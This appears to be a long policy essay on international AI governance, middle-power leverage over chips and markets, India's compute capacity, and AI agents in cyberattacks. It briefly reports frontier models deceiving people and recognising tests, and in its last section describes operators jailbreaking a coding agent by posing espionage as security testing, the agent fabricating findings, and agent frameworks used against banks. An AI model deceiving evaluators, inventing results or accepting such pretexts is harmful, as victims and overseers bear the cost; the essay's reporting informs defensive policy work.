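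Nuclear testing shows that verification can sometimes work without the consent of the country being monitored. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several have not, including the United States, China and India. Its monitoring network of about 300 stations operates anyway and has detected every North Korean test, because shock waves cross borders. Training runs are harder to detect from outside. Satellites can spot a big data centre by its size and cooling equipment, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or serving customers.

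### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses into weapons. A country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. If their findings do not match the declaration, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The agency also helps its members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as radiotherapy.

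One encouraging part of the precedent is that governments let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported this at the height of the Cold War, largely because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails over who is inspected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept it only at sites they choose to offer. An agency for frontier AI would mainly have to inspect the most powerful countries, because the labs are in the United States and China, and the countries asking for inspections have little or nothing to inspect.

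Nuclear material is also much easier to count. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and anyone who steals it has to physically move it. A thief can copy a trained model onto a few hard drives without removing the original. Chips are a better equivalent to plutonium, since they are physical objects and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of them. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same chips, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its limit. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed much more slowly.

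A third difference is that inspectors would find it harder to recognize misuse of AI. They can usually tell a power station from a bomb factory, but the same AI model can find a flaw in a hospital's software for the hospital or for a criminal, and an inspector who looked only at the model could not tell which it was for.

None of this rules out an AI agency, but it changes which parts could come first. An incident registry and shared tests need only willing members. Inspections inside labs would have to wait for the United States and China to join, unless the companies and their governments agreed to let inspectors in earlier.

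### What the United Nations has produced

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of two bodies the UN has set up for AI, met in July 2026. It gives governments a place to talk but cannot adopt binding rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, asked for a conversation that is "global, inclusive and grounded in evidence", according to UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. In the same report, Bengio said that nothing suggested AI development would slow down, and that tests had shown frontier models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested.

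Bengio co-chairs the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is meant to give governments a common account of the evidence. According to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*, the panel published its first thematic brief on the day of the Call, examining an incident involving AI agents and describing a possible loss of human control as a collective-security concern. This wording matters because collective security is the Security Council's responsibility. Two days later, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, addressed the Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

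In his farewell address that week, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that he had also endorsed the idea of the new institution. Trump, speaking to the same assembly, rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The scientists, the Secretary-General and the heads of two frontier labs were asking for roughly the same thing, but the UN could not produce an agreement over American opposition.

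### From Bletchley to New Delhi and Paris

A separate series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where governments agreed on a declaration that frontier AI could create substantial risks through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. The UK government named India among those endorsing the declaration, and the United States and China endorsed it too. No later statement on frontier risk has had such clear support from all three countries.

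In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU went further and agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. They listed factors an assessor might consider, such as a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how people might misuse it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* judged the statement short on specifics. The countries had planned to finish the thresholds by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit did not adopt any, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration. More than two years ago, then, governments promised the capability thresholds in the Call for Control, and they have yet to write them.

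The series had changed its subject by the time it reached New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi Declaration set up voluntary frameworks and platforms for countries to share AI resources, uses and expertise. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and several Indian developers also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to analyse how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and uses, according to The Indian Express' *Fortune and future in AI, not fear… it’s for global good*.

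These promises have some value for safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might comply in Marathi. But they don't limit what a lab may train. India used its turn as host to promote AI adoption, and the companies gave it a promise that required little of them.

Campaigners had wanted something stricter. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and public figures launched in September 2025, asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. The agreement would include a list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee it, according to Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*. Less than a month before the deadline, governments have none of these in place.

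The nearest thing to an agreement with the labs is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026. Nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain) signed it, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The text, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened, which the September demand for testing before deployment did not clearly cover. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that ministries in countries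 such as Sierra Leone or Finland could compare them.

In other respects the text is weaker. In September the leaders proposed an international institution, but the November signatories promised only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which a lab could interpret in many ways. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the document has no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, and India was again missing.

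Even so, the Paris Call shows that outside governments can get commitments from American labs without the US government signing. This is weak evidence against Leicht's view that outsiders should leave the development of frontier models alone, because the commitments are voluntary and partly repeat what the labs had already promised. Britain wants to continue the work during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, but it works by consensus, so any of them could block a text.

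### A coalition that would not wait for Washington

Alex Amadori and colleagues propose a much more forceful plan in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They consider a middle power watching the United States and China race towards superintelligence. The middle power would be at the winner's mercy if the winner kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone might die if it didn't. Amadori and colleagues conclude that middle powers should try to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and should begin without the superpowers.

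Members of the coalition would first accept limits on dangerous AI research at home, with inspections. They would restrict exports of AI chips and software to countries outside the agreement and imports of AI services from them. The treaty would list red lines in advance and attach a penalty to each. As an outside country moved closer to superintelligence, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally cut it off economically. In the most extreme case, they could treat the country's project as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

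All members would act at once, which would make it harder to retaliate against them. If India alone sanctioned the United States, the United States could direct all its retaliation at India, but if forty countries did so together, it would have to spread its retaliation among them or pick a few and look arbitrary. Because the penalties would be fixed in advance, nobody would have to persuade a nervous cabinet to approve them in the middle of a crisis.

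But the plan has serious problems. The first members would lose the most, because they would give up American AI services while the coalition was still too small to put much pressure on other countries. India's losses would be particularly large because of its IT exports. A treaty can reduce these early losses by taking effect only once enough countries have joined. But which countries join matters more than how many, since an export ban on chip-making equipment would have little effect unless the countries that make the equipment take part.

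The plan's last step, a threat of force, is hard to believe when the target is the United States or China. Both are nuclear powers, and the threat might provoke the sort of war the plan is meant to avoid. Without that step, the plan is essentially a sanctions treaty. It might still slow a lab that depended on foreign chips, but it would be much less likely to stop a government that thought superintelligence would decide the future of the world.

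### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Chatham House thinks middle powers are stronger together, but expects coordination among them to become feasible only after a crisis. The response to the Chernobyl accident gives this view some support. For decades, governments had failed to agree on a convention obliging countries to notify others of nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl, which the Soviet Union said nothing about for two days, they adopted one within five months.

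But that agreement came quickly partly because the convention's drafters could build on earlier work. The IAEA already existed, and the year before the accident its experts had drawn up guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that cross borders. In the same way, countries could now agree on what an AI incident is, how to report it and how to test for dangerous abilities, and have a text ready when governments become willing to sign. The Call for Control is more useful as this kind of preparation than as a restraint on anyone today.

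The Hugging Face break-in was a small crisis that led to two non-binding statements within four months. A larger crisis might lead to a treaty, but it could also have the opposite effect if governments decided that their only protection against other people's AI was stronger AI of their own. For those who fear that humanity could permanently lose control of AI, a plan that begins after the disaster would come too late.

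### The demand for action at home

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, welcomed the September calls but wanted measures that governments can enforce immediately. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, listed four: licences requiring companies to guarantee a system is safe before developing it and again before releasing it; liability for harm, including criminal liability for executives; a halt to the most dangerous capabilities; and barring companies that do not comply from the market. Above all he wants to stop recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI does much of the work of building its own successor. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published the same day with support from CeSIA and The Future Society, also urged governments to limit RSI.

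Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, is more impatient and says a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' reckless behaviour, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He also thinks European law and existing American laws against computer break-ins would be enough if authorities enforced them.

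This is good advice for Brussels and Washington, but it is less useful to a country like India. If the Indian parliament required a licence to train a frontier model, OpenAI, which trains its models elsewhere, could ignore the requirement unless India threatened to shut it out of the Indian market. So most countries would have to use Aguirre's fourth measure to enforce the other three. Recursive self-improvement is even harder to halt from outside, because it happens inside the lab and need not involve any product on sale.

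Market exclusion also works better when countries do it together. A lab might accept losing Norway, and perhaps even India, but it would be much more reluctant to lose twenty countries and the EU. A shared standard makes joint exclusion possible, because each government can use the same test and the company has to meet only one set of requirements. National enforcement and international standards therefore depend on each other more than either camp suggests.

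### Whether limits would freeze the gap

Indian leaders talk about AI governance mainly as a question of who gets the technology. During the week of the Call, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that AI must not create new divides and that the Global South should make sure its concerns "do not get deprioritised", Outlook India reports. At the New Delhi summit, Modi contrasted India with "some countries and companies" that treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret. Their words reflect a fear that countries leading in AI could use safety rules to keep the others behind, though neither man was arguing against the Call.

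The fear has a precedent in India's experience with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which an Indian diplomat may well remember on hearing Støre propose an IAEA for AI. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. India tested its first device in 1974, has never signed, and has long called the treaty discriminatory. After that test, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales, and Indian reactors went without foreign fuel and parts for decades.

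Whether limits on AI would have the same effect depends on what they limit. If the best American model scored 100 on some agreed measure and the best Indian model scored 60, a ceiling at 100 would stop the American lab and let the Indian one catch up. A rule that halved everyone's rate of progress would keep the gap at 40 points if both labs had been improving at the same speed. The worst rule for India would be a costly licence for any model above 80, since the American lab would have passed 80 before the licence existed and the Indian lab would have to pay for one to get past it.

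The fear therefore applies least to the kind of ceiling OpenAI has proposed and most to licensing and export controls. A licensing requirement could also exempt developers far from the frontier. For example, a requirement that applied only above California's compute threshold might not cover the model that Sarvam plans.

Indian opinion isn't uniform either. In its editorial *Let AI safety catch up*, The Indian Express supported international cooperation to limit the most dangerous uses of superintelligent AI, such as cyberwarfare and bioterrorism. It also wanted governments to require the access for independent evaluators that the labs had promised voluntarily.

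The IAEA suggests how a bargain might look. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology in return. The Call's second demand is a modest version of this, and would give every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation. But Modi had asked for something different at the G7, where he said that all democratic nations should have access to frontier models so that they can protect their critical infrastructure. Finland and Norway can offer India evaluators and a place in the discussions, but not access to the models that American companies own.

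## The view that influence comes from chips, markets and shared models

Joint statements ask the labs and the superpowers to accept limits, but some people think both will listen only to countries that have something they need. A frontier lab in California runs on chips that Taiwanese factories make with Dutch machines and package with Korean memory. It also needs electricity, engineers and paying customers, many of them abroad. A government that controls one of these could bargain by threatening to withhold it or offering more. Interest in the idea grew after June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models for almost three weeks.

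### Four possible futures

The value of this bargaining power depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sets out four scenarios based on two variables. The first is how fast the frontier advances. The second, which the paper calls the "frontier premium", is how much better the strongest systems are than open-source models and other inexpensive substitutes.

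In Chokepoint World, AI progresses fast and the leading developers are far ahead of the rest. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, partly because the labs have learned to prevent distillation. The United States also keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has both the motive and the means to restrict access to the best models. The paper advises some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain, or some other form of mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

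The names of the other three scenarios suggest what each would require. Tiered Access fits a large gap and slower progress, where the owners of the best models decide who gets which version and a country has time to bargain for a better one. Transform or Die fits a small gap and fast progress, where a country would be hard to cut off but its industries would have to reorganise around AI before their competitors did. Adopt for Advantage fits a small gap and slow progress, where good models are cheap everywhere and the countries that use them best gain the most. India's IT ministry is in effect planning for the last scenario, while Leicht expects something closer to the first.

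Because the future is uncertain, Phillips-Robins and colleagues look for moves that would be useful in several scenarios. They think chokepoints are valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a big bet that succeeded. Other bets of that period failed, including Japan's decade-long Fifth Generation computer project, which was meant to make the country the world leader in AI but brought it little commercial benefit.

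The four scenarios also take the speed of AI progress as given. In them, a middle power prepares for fast progress but does not expect to change its pace.

### Chipmaking equipment

ASML in the Netherlands is the company outside the United States and China most likely to give its government leverage. It makes all of the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and no competitor has managed to build one. A laser produces the light by hitting droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heating them to 220,000 degrees.

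*Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, a Harvard researcher who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tests how much power this gives the Dutch government. Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China some of its older machines, known as DUV immersion machines.

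The Dutch bargained less successfully than their delay in restricting sales to China suggests. In October 2022 Washington restricted its own companies' sales to China, which an American official called a "down payment" on what was to come. The Dutch rules came only in June 2023, and ASML kept shipping under licence for months. China's share of its sales rose from 14% to 29% that year. But the two governments had agreed on the timetable beforehand, and the Dutch revoked licences in January 2024 after the Americans complained about the extra shipments. Washington had meanwhile claimed the right to control some less advanced ASML machines under American law. None of the former US officials mentioned Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and some of them regretted it.

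The Dutch position was weak because ASML depends on the United States. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for EUV machines, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if the superpower cannot easily replace the product, would lose more than the middle power from a cut-off, and could not quickly force the middle power to back down by retaliating. ASML meets the first condition but probably not the other two.

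This is one case, and former officials may play down how much an ally worried them. The Dutch also never threatened to stop supplying the chipmakers that American labs rely on. Marks, in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, is more optimistic, because both superpowers still depend on many supply chains and neither can control every link. That is true, but to have influence, a country must control a particular link and be able to withstand the consequences of cutting it. An administration that cares less about alliances than Biden's did would also be quicker to retaliate.

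India has no equivalent of ASML. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects in six states, with commitments of more than 1.64 trillion rupees, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). These projects may eventually make India a significant chip producer, but a country gains little leverage from making chips that others can also make.

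### Memory, materials and Pax Silica

South Korean companies lead in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply data fast enough to keep it running. Japan supplies wafers, materials and equipment for making chips. Stopping these supplies would hurt American chip companies within months. South Korea would also lose some of its most valuable exports and endanger its relations with the United States, which helps defend it against North Korea.

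South Korea has chosen to make itself useful to the United States, and *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes this alignment as a way of building industrial and geopolitical leverage. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) likewise advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their supplies to apply pressure, since threats would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. Under this approach, a country that controls a chokepoint can discourage the United States from cutting it off, but will find it hard to use that control to demand something new.

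India makes no advanced memory, but it joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative at the New Delhi summit in February. The initiative covers minerals, semiconductors, computing power and models, and had 24 signatories by September, Brookings reports. India benefits mainly as a buyer. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said in November that American restrictions on chip exports did not apply to Indian data centres and that India was "seen as a trusted partner", according to NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*. He added that India's AI programme does not depend on Nvidia alone, because it also uses AMD chips and Google's own processors. All three companies are American, so using several suppliers helps India if one has a shortage, but does not protect it from American export restrictions.

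Members of Pax Silica may have to stay out of some other initiatives. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that called Pax Silica a commitment and ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings thinks the immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

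### Markets, data centres and people

India has more leverage as a market. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the EU's members should make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release safety tests and independent audits. The EU already attaches some conditions through its AI Act. If India had to shut out a model that failed, its IT exporters would be among the first to suffer, because their foreign competitors could still use it.

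India also has many AI users but spends relatively little on AI. Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar says the country consumes a few trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day and imports most of them, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*. Sarvam charges 25 rupees per million tokens of output from its updated model. At that price, three trillion tokens would cost 75 million rupees a day, or around 300 million dollars a year. The true bill is higher because frontier models cost many times more, but it is still small next to the more than 700 billion dollars that five American technology companies expected to invest in 2026. India may matter more as a future customer than for what it spends now. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes emerging economies as increasingly important customers and suppliers, and argues that the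 United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads among them.

Data centres need land and a lot of electricity, which Norway, Canada and the Gulf states can offer. Like Leicht, the research organisation Forethought recommends that countries host data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models. It thinks this would also strengthen the labs in disputes with their own government. Before construction, a lab can make countries compete to host a data centre. The host country has more power once the data centre is built, because nobody can move the building, but the chips inside age quickly and the US government can refuse to license new ones.

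The economist Cristina Caffarra attacks such bargains in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She objects to offering American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks, and expects closer integration with frontier labs to make Europe more dependent on them. Her objection is strongest when the country delivers its side of the bargain first, because a power station takes years to build and the lab's government can quickly make the promised access worthless, as the June cut-off showed.

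India does attract such investment. In February it agreed to host a supercomputer that the Emirati group G42 will build with the American company Cerebras. Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) explains that the money is Emirati, the chips are American, and Indian rules will require the data to stay in the country. These rules give India control over the data, but India still needs American permission for the next generation of chips.

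India also has a very large pool of engineers and is the second-largest contributor to AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But a government cannot withhold people as it can withhold machines, because it would have to stop citizens from taking jobs in California, which would be illiberal and unpopular. It can make staying more attractive, which for an AI researcher largely means having enough chips to work with.

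### The threat to switch

A country can also threaten to stop buying American models and use open-weight ones instead. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that a bloc such as India, France and Japan could use this threat to get better terms if it faced restrictions on models or chips. Unlike a lithography monopoly, this option is open to any country with the computers to run the models.

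Krishnan says parts of the Indian government already use open-weight models because these keep data inside the country. In November Sarvam launched a service that runs DeepSeek, Kimi and other models on chips in India. Critics asked why a company with state support was selling Chinese models, but Krishnan saw nothing wrong with it (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*).

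If India switched to open-weight models, it would lose whatever advantage the best closed models have over them. If that gap is small, India would lose little by switching, but it also has less to fear from being cut off. In Chokepoint World, India would most need the threat to switch, but the threat would be least believable because everyone would know how much India would lose by carrying it out. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. India could keep running the ones it had already downloaded, even in a dispute with Beijing, but it would depend on Chinese companies for better ones.

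### How far India's own models are from the frontier

Good Indian models would make the threat to switch more convincing. The government's IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (a little over a billion dollars), subsidises computing power and has selected 20 proposals for Indian models. The largest Indian model that anyone can download is Sarvam 105B, which Sarvam trained from scratch in India and released in February 2026.

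The model has about 105 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, roughly 10 billion according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens, as the company states in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. A standard formula then gives a good estimate of the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

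6 × (10 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

The result is about 1/140 of California's 10^26 threshold. The formula leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, but these would have needed more than a hundred times the main stage's compute to reach the threshold. Mistral's cluster of 3,800 chips could have done the same work in a day or two. By Sarvam's own figures, the model scored 45% on a test of fixing bugs in real software, against 67% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025.

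India's newer models are smaller. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* describes a model with 3.6 billion active parameters trained on 6.5 trillion tokens, which implies a fifth of the compute of Sarvam 105B. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would be a big step up, but if it used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, it would need 6 × 10^24 operations, still only a seventeenth of the threshold.

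The shortage of chips is less severe than these numbers suggest. The Mission had more than 45,000 chips available by June. If they were all as fast as Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second, and worked together at 40% efficiency, they could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over two months. But the chips are of several types and belong to different companies. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports 15 providers, and the 237 projects share the 9.3 million hours of chip time that the government has allocated. On the same assumptions, those hours would provide about 13% of the operations needed to reach the threshold.

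India could concentrate its chips on one model, but universities and small companies would then have to wait longer than they already do. The start-up ZenteiQ trained on Google's processors because ordinary AI chips would have taken another three to four months to arrive, according to Sharma in *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models*. As with Mistral, reaching the threshold would not by itself put India at the frontier.

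### A shared frontier model

If one country cannot afford a frontier model, several might build one together. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make this case in *Access is Not Safety*, written for the Alva Myrdal Centre, a group at Uppsala University that studies nuclear disarmament. They start with Sweden, which could adopt foreign models and risk losing access to them, or limit its use of AI and risk falling irreversibly behind. They propose that countries in this position pool chips, energy, data and researchers. A small group would start the project, share the costs and the main decisions, and admit other countries once its institutions worked.

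Distance used to prevent chips at different sites from training a model together. Such chips normally exchange results at every step, so they need very fast connections and have to sit close together. In newer forms of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites exchange and merge their changes. Ordinary long-distance cables can carry that much data. But nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. Distributed training would also only let Europe combine the chips it has, and Europe has only about a tenth of the AI computing power of the United States.

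The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a similar plan, *Capability club*, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It names India as a possible member, alongside Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Members would share their computing centres and look for cheaper ways to build advanced AI. The EU would open its planned "gigafactories", sites with up to 100,000 advanced chips, to partners that paid a contribution and shared their own facilities. With chips like Mistral's, one such site could perform 10^26 operations in under two weeks. But Brookings does not expect the first gigafactory to operate until about mid-2028, and the frontier will have advanced by then.

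Brookings also compares Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to build shared cloud services, to show how such a project might be run. Airbus succeeded because a single company was responsible for delivering aircraft and airlines had placed binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little money and no product, and it never produced a rival to the big American cloud providers. Brookings would start with industrial AI and use binding government purchases to guarantee demand. Even this narrower effort would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, while the likely European sources could supply tens of billions.

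In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht also expects the United States to tempt members away from the coalition one at a time with data centres and exemptions from export controls. He would build the coalition around the EU, Canada and Australia, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He does not list India as a candidate. He wants members to commit most of their money and staff in advance, so that leaving is harder. Members would probably still need American chips. Japan's industrial AI project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to American export rules.

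### Access to the models and influence over the pace

Suppose India offers a lab cheap land and power in exchange for guaranteed access to the lab's best models. Indian hospitals get better tools to defend their networks, and the lab gets more computing power to train its next model. If that model also helps attackers, India has helped speed up the development it wanted protection from. The same goes for a country that uses its memory chips or its market to win access, which may make it safer than its neighbours but does nothing to slow frontier AI development.

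A shared frontier project could speed up the race further. It would add a publicly funded competitor, and the existing labs might hurry to stay ahead. It would also give more people in more countries access to the model's files, which would create more chances to steal them.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that access does not make AI safe, but argue that members of a partnership, unlike customers, could decide what behaviour to reward in training and how carefully to test. They admit that this would not make the partnership "safety-leaning by default". The European Council on Foreign Relations would leave rules for later because most middle powers currently care more about innovation. That is worrying because governments that had spent billions on catching up would be under heavy pressure to keep going.

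If a project with a tenth of America's computing power is too small to affect the race much, it would also give its members little influence over it. A model somewhat behind the frontier might be the best compromise. Public researchers could use it to study safeguards during training, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model, and its owners would bring practical experience to negotiations over common limits. A ceiling like the one OpenAI has proposed would also remove some of the pressure by letting those behind catch up.

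A better reply is that countries can use the same leverage to demand something different. LaForge and Orr would use market access to obtain testing and audits, and a lab that had to pass a serious test before selling in thirty countries would have a reason to spend longer on safeguards. Chipmaking equipment affects the pace of AI development even more directly. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and if it made fewer, the world's supply of computing power would grow more slowly. The effect would take years because factories would keep using the machines they have, and the Netherlands would have to withstand American retaliation in the meantime. The Netherlands signed the Call for Control, but the Call's demands do not mention chip machines.

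India could make entry to its market conditional on such a demand, though probably only together with other countries. It would then have to decide how much access to frontier models to give up in return. At the G7 summit, Modi asked for both that access and common standards. If India bargains for both at once, Washington can ignore the request for common standards and grant only the access, since it gives up little by doing so and can withdraw the access later.

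## What AI agents have done and can do to computer networks

India asks for frontier models partly to defend its banks, hospitals and power grids. How badly it needs them depends on what AI agents can do to a network. The evidence comes from real break-ins and from tests in which researchers let a model attack a simulated company. In most real cases, agents have used familiar methods faster and against more targets. In the newest test, agents got through a well-protected network whose builders had not deliberately left a way in.

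### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose a criminal wants a hospital's patient records. She begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of the hospital's computers she can reach from the internet and what software they run. She then gets a foothold, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw the hospital has not fixed. The first machine rarely holds what she wants, so she looks for passwords and careless settings that give her more access, then moves from machine to machine. When she reaches the records, she copies them and may also lock the originals and demand a ransom.

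Ordinary software has long automated single steps of an attack, such as checking thousands of addresses for an outdated program. But a person still had to read the results, choose what to try next and work out why an attempt had failed. An agent can do this work itself at any hour, and many copies can run at once. The operator also needs less skill, because the agent can interpret error messages that the operator would not understand.

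The fall in cost may matter most to poor countries. An attack is worth making when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from a success, and c is the cost of trying. Say a skilled person needs 20 hours for an attempt, at 100 dollars an hour, and one attempt in twenty succeeds. A success then has to bring in more than 40,000 dollars. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, a long simulated attack with a leading closed model from early 2026 cost about 85 dollars. At that price, and with the same success rate, 1,700 dollars is enough. Many small clinics that were never worth a criminal's time would be worth it then. The comparison flatters that model, which did not finish the simulated attack on average, but newer models do better.

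### Attackers who use agents

In September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using its coding agent, a case it disclosed in November. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the operators got the model to do the work by falsely presenting it as defensive security testing. They then used the model against about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

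Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work by hand. The 80 to 90% figure covers only the tactical work; people chose the targets and built the system that directed the model.

In July 2026 ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's defences, appeared on GitHub, so attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. ARTEX has no model of its own and directs others, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi, through an attack. The FBI says attackers had begun misusing it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that in some cases intruders went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. The FBI found mostly Chinese models on the attackers' own installations, above all cheap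 versions of DeepSeek that did not visibly resist requests described as security testing.

Most attempted break-ins still fail. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives figures for two campaigns by groups that security companies link to China. In October, one group tried to break into more than 2,250 organisations through a backup service they all used, and investigators confirmed at least 162 break-ins, about 7%. The other targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine. A team working by hand would have little reason to attempt so many break-ins at such low success rates, but an agent can fail hundreds of times with little extra effort from the attackers.

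Some of the clearest harm has been in South Korea, which has no frontier lab. Police there arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. A separate attacker used ARTEX with Claude agents against three large Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. India has warned its financial companies about similar attacks.

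ARTEX's creator took it down on 8 October because of the abuse, but this did little good. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet by late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers.

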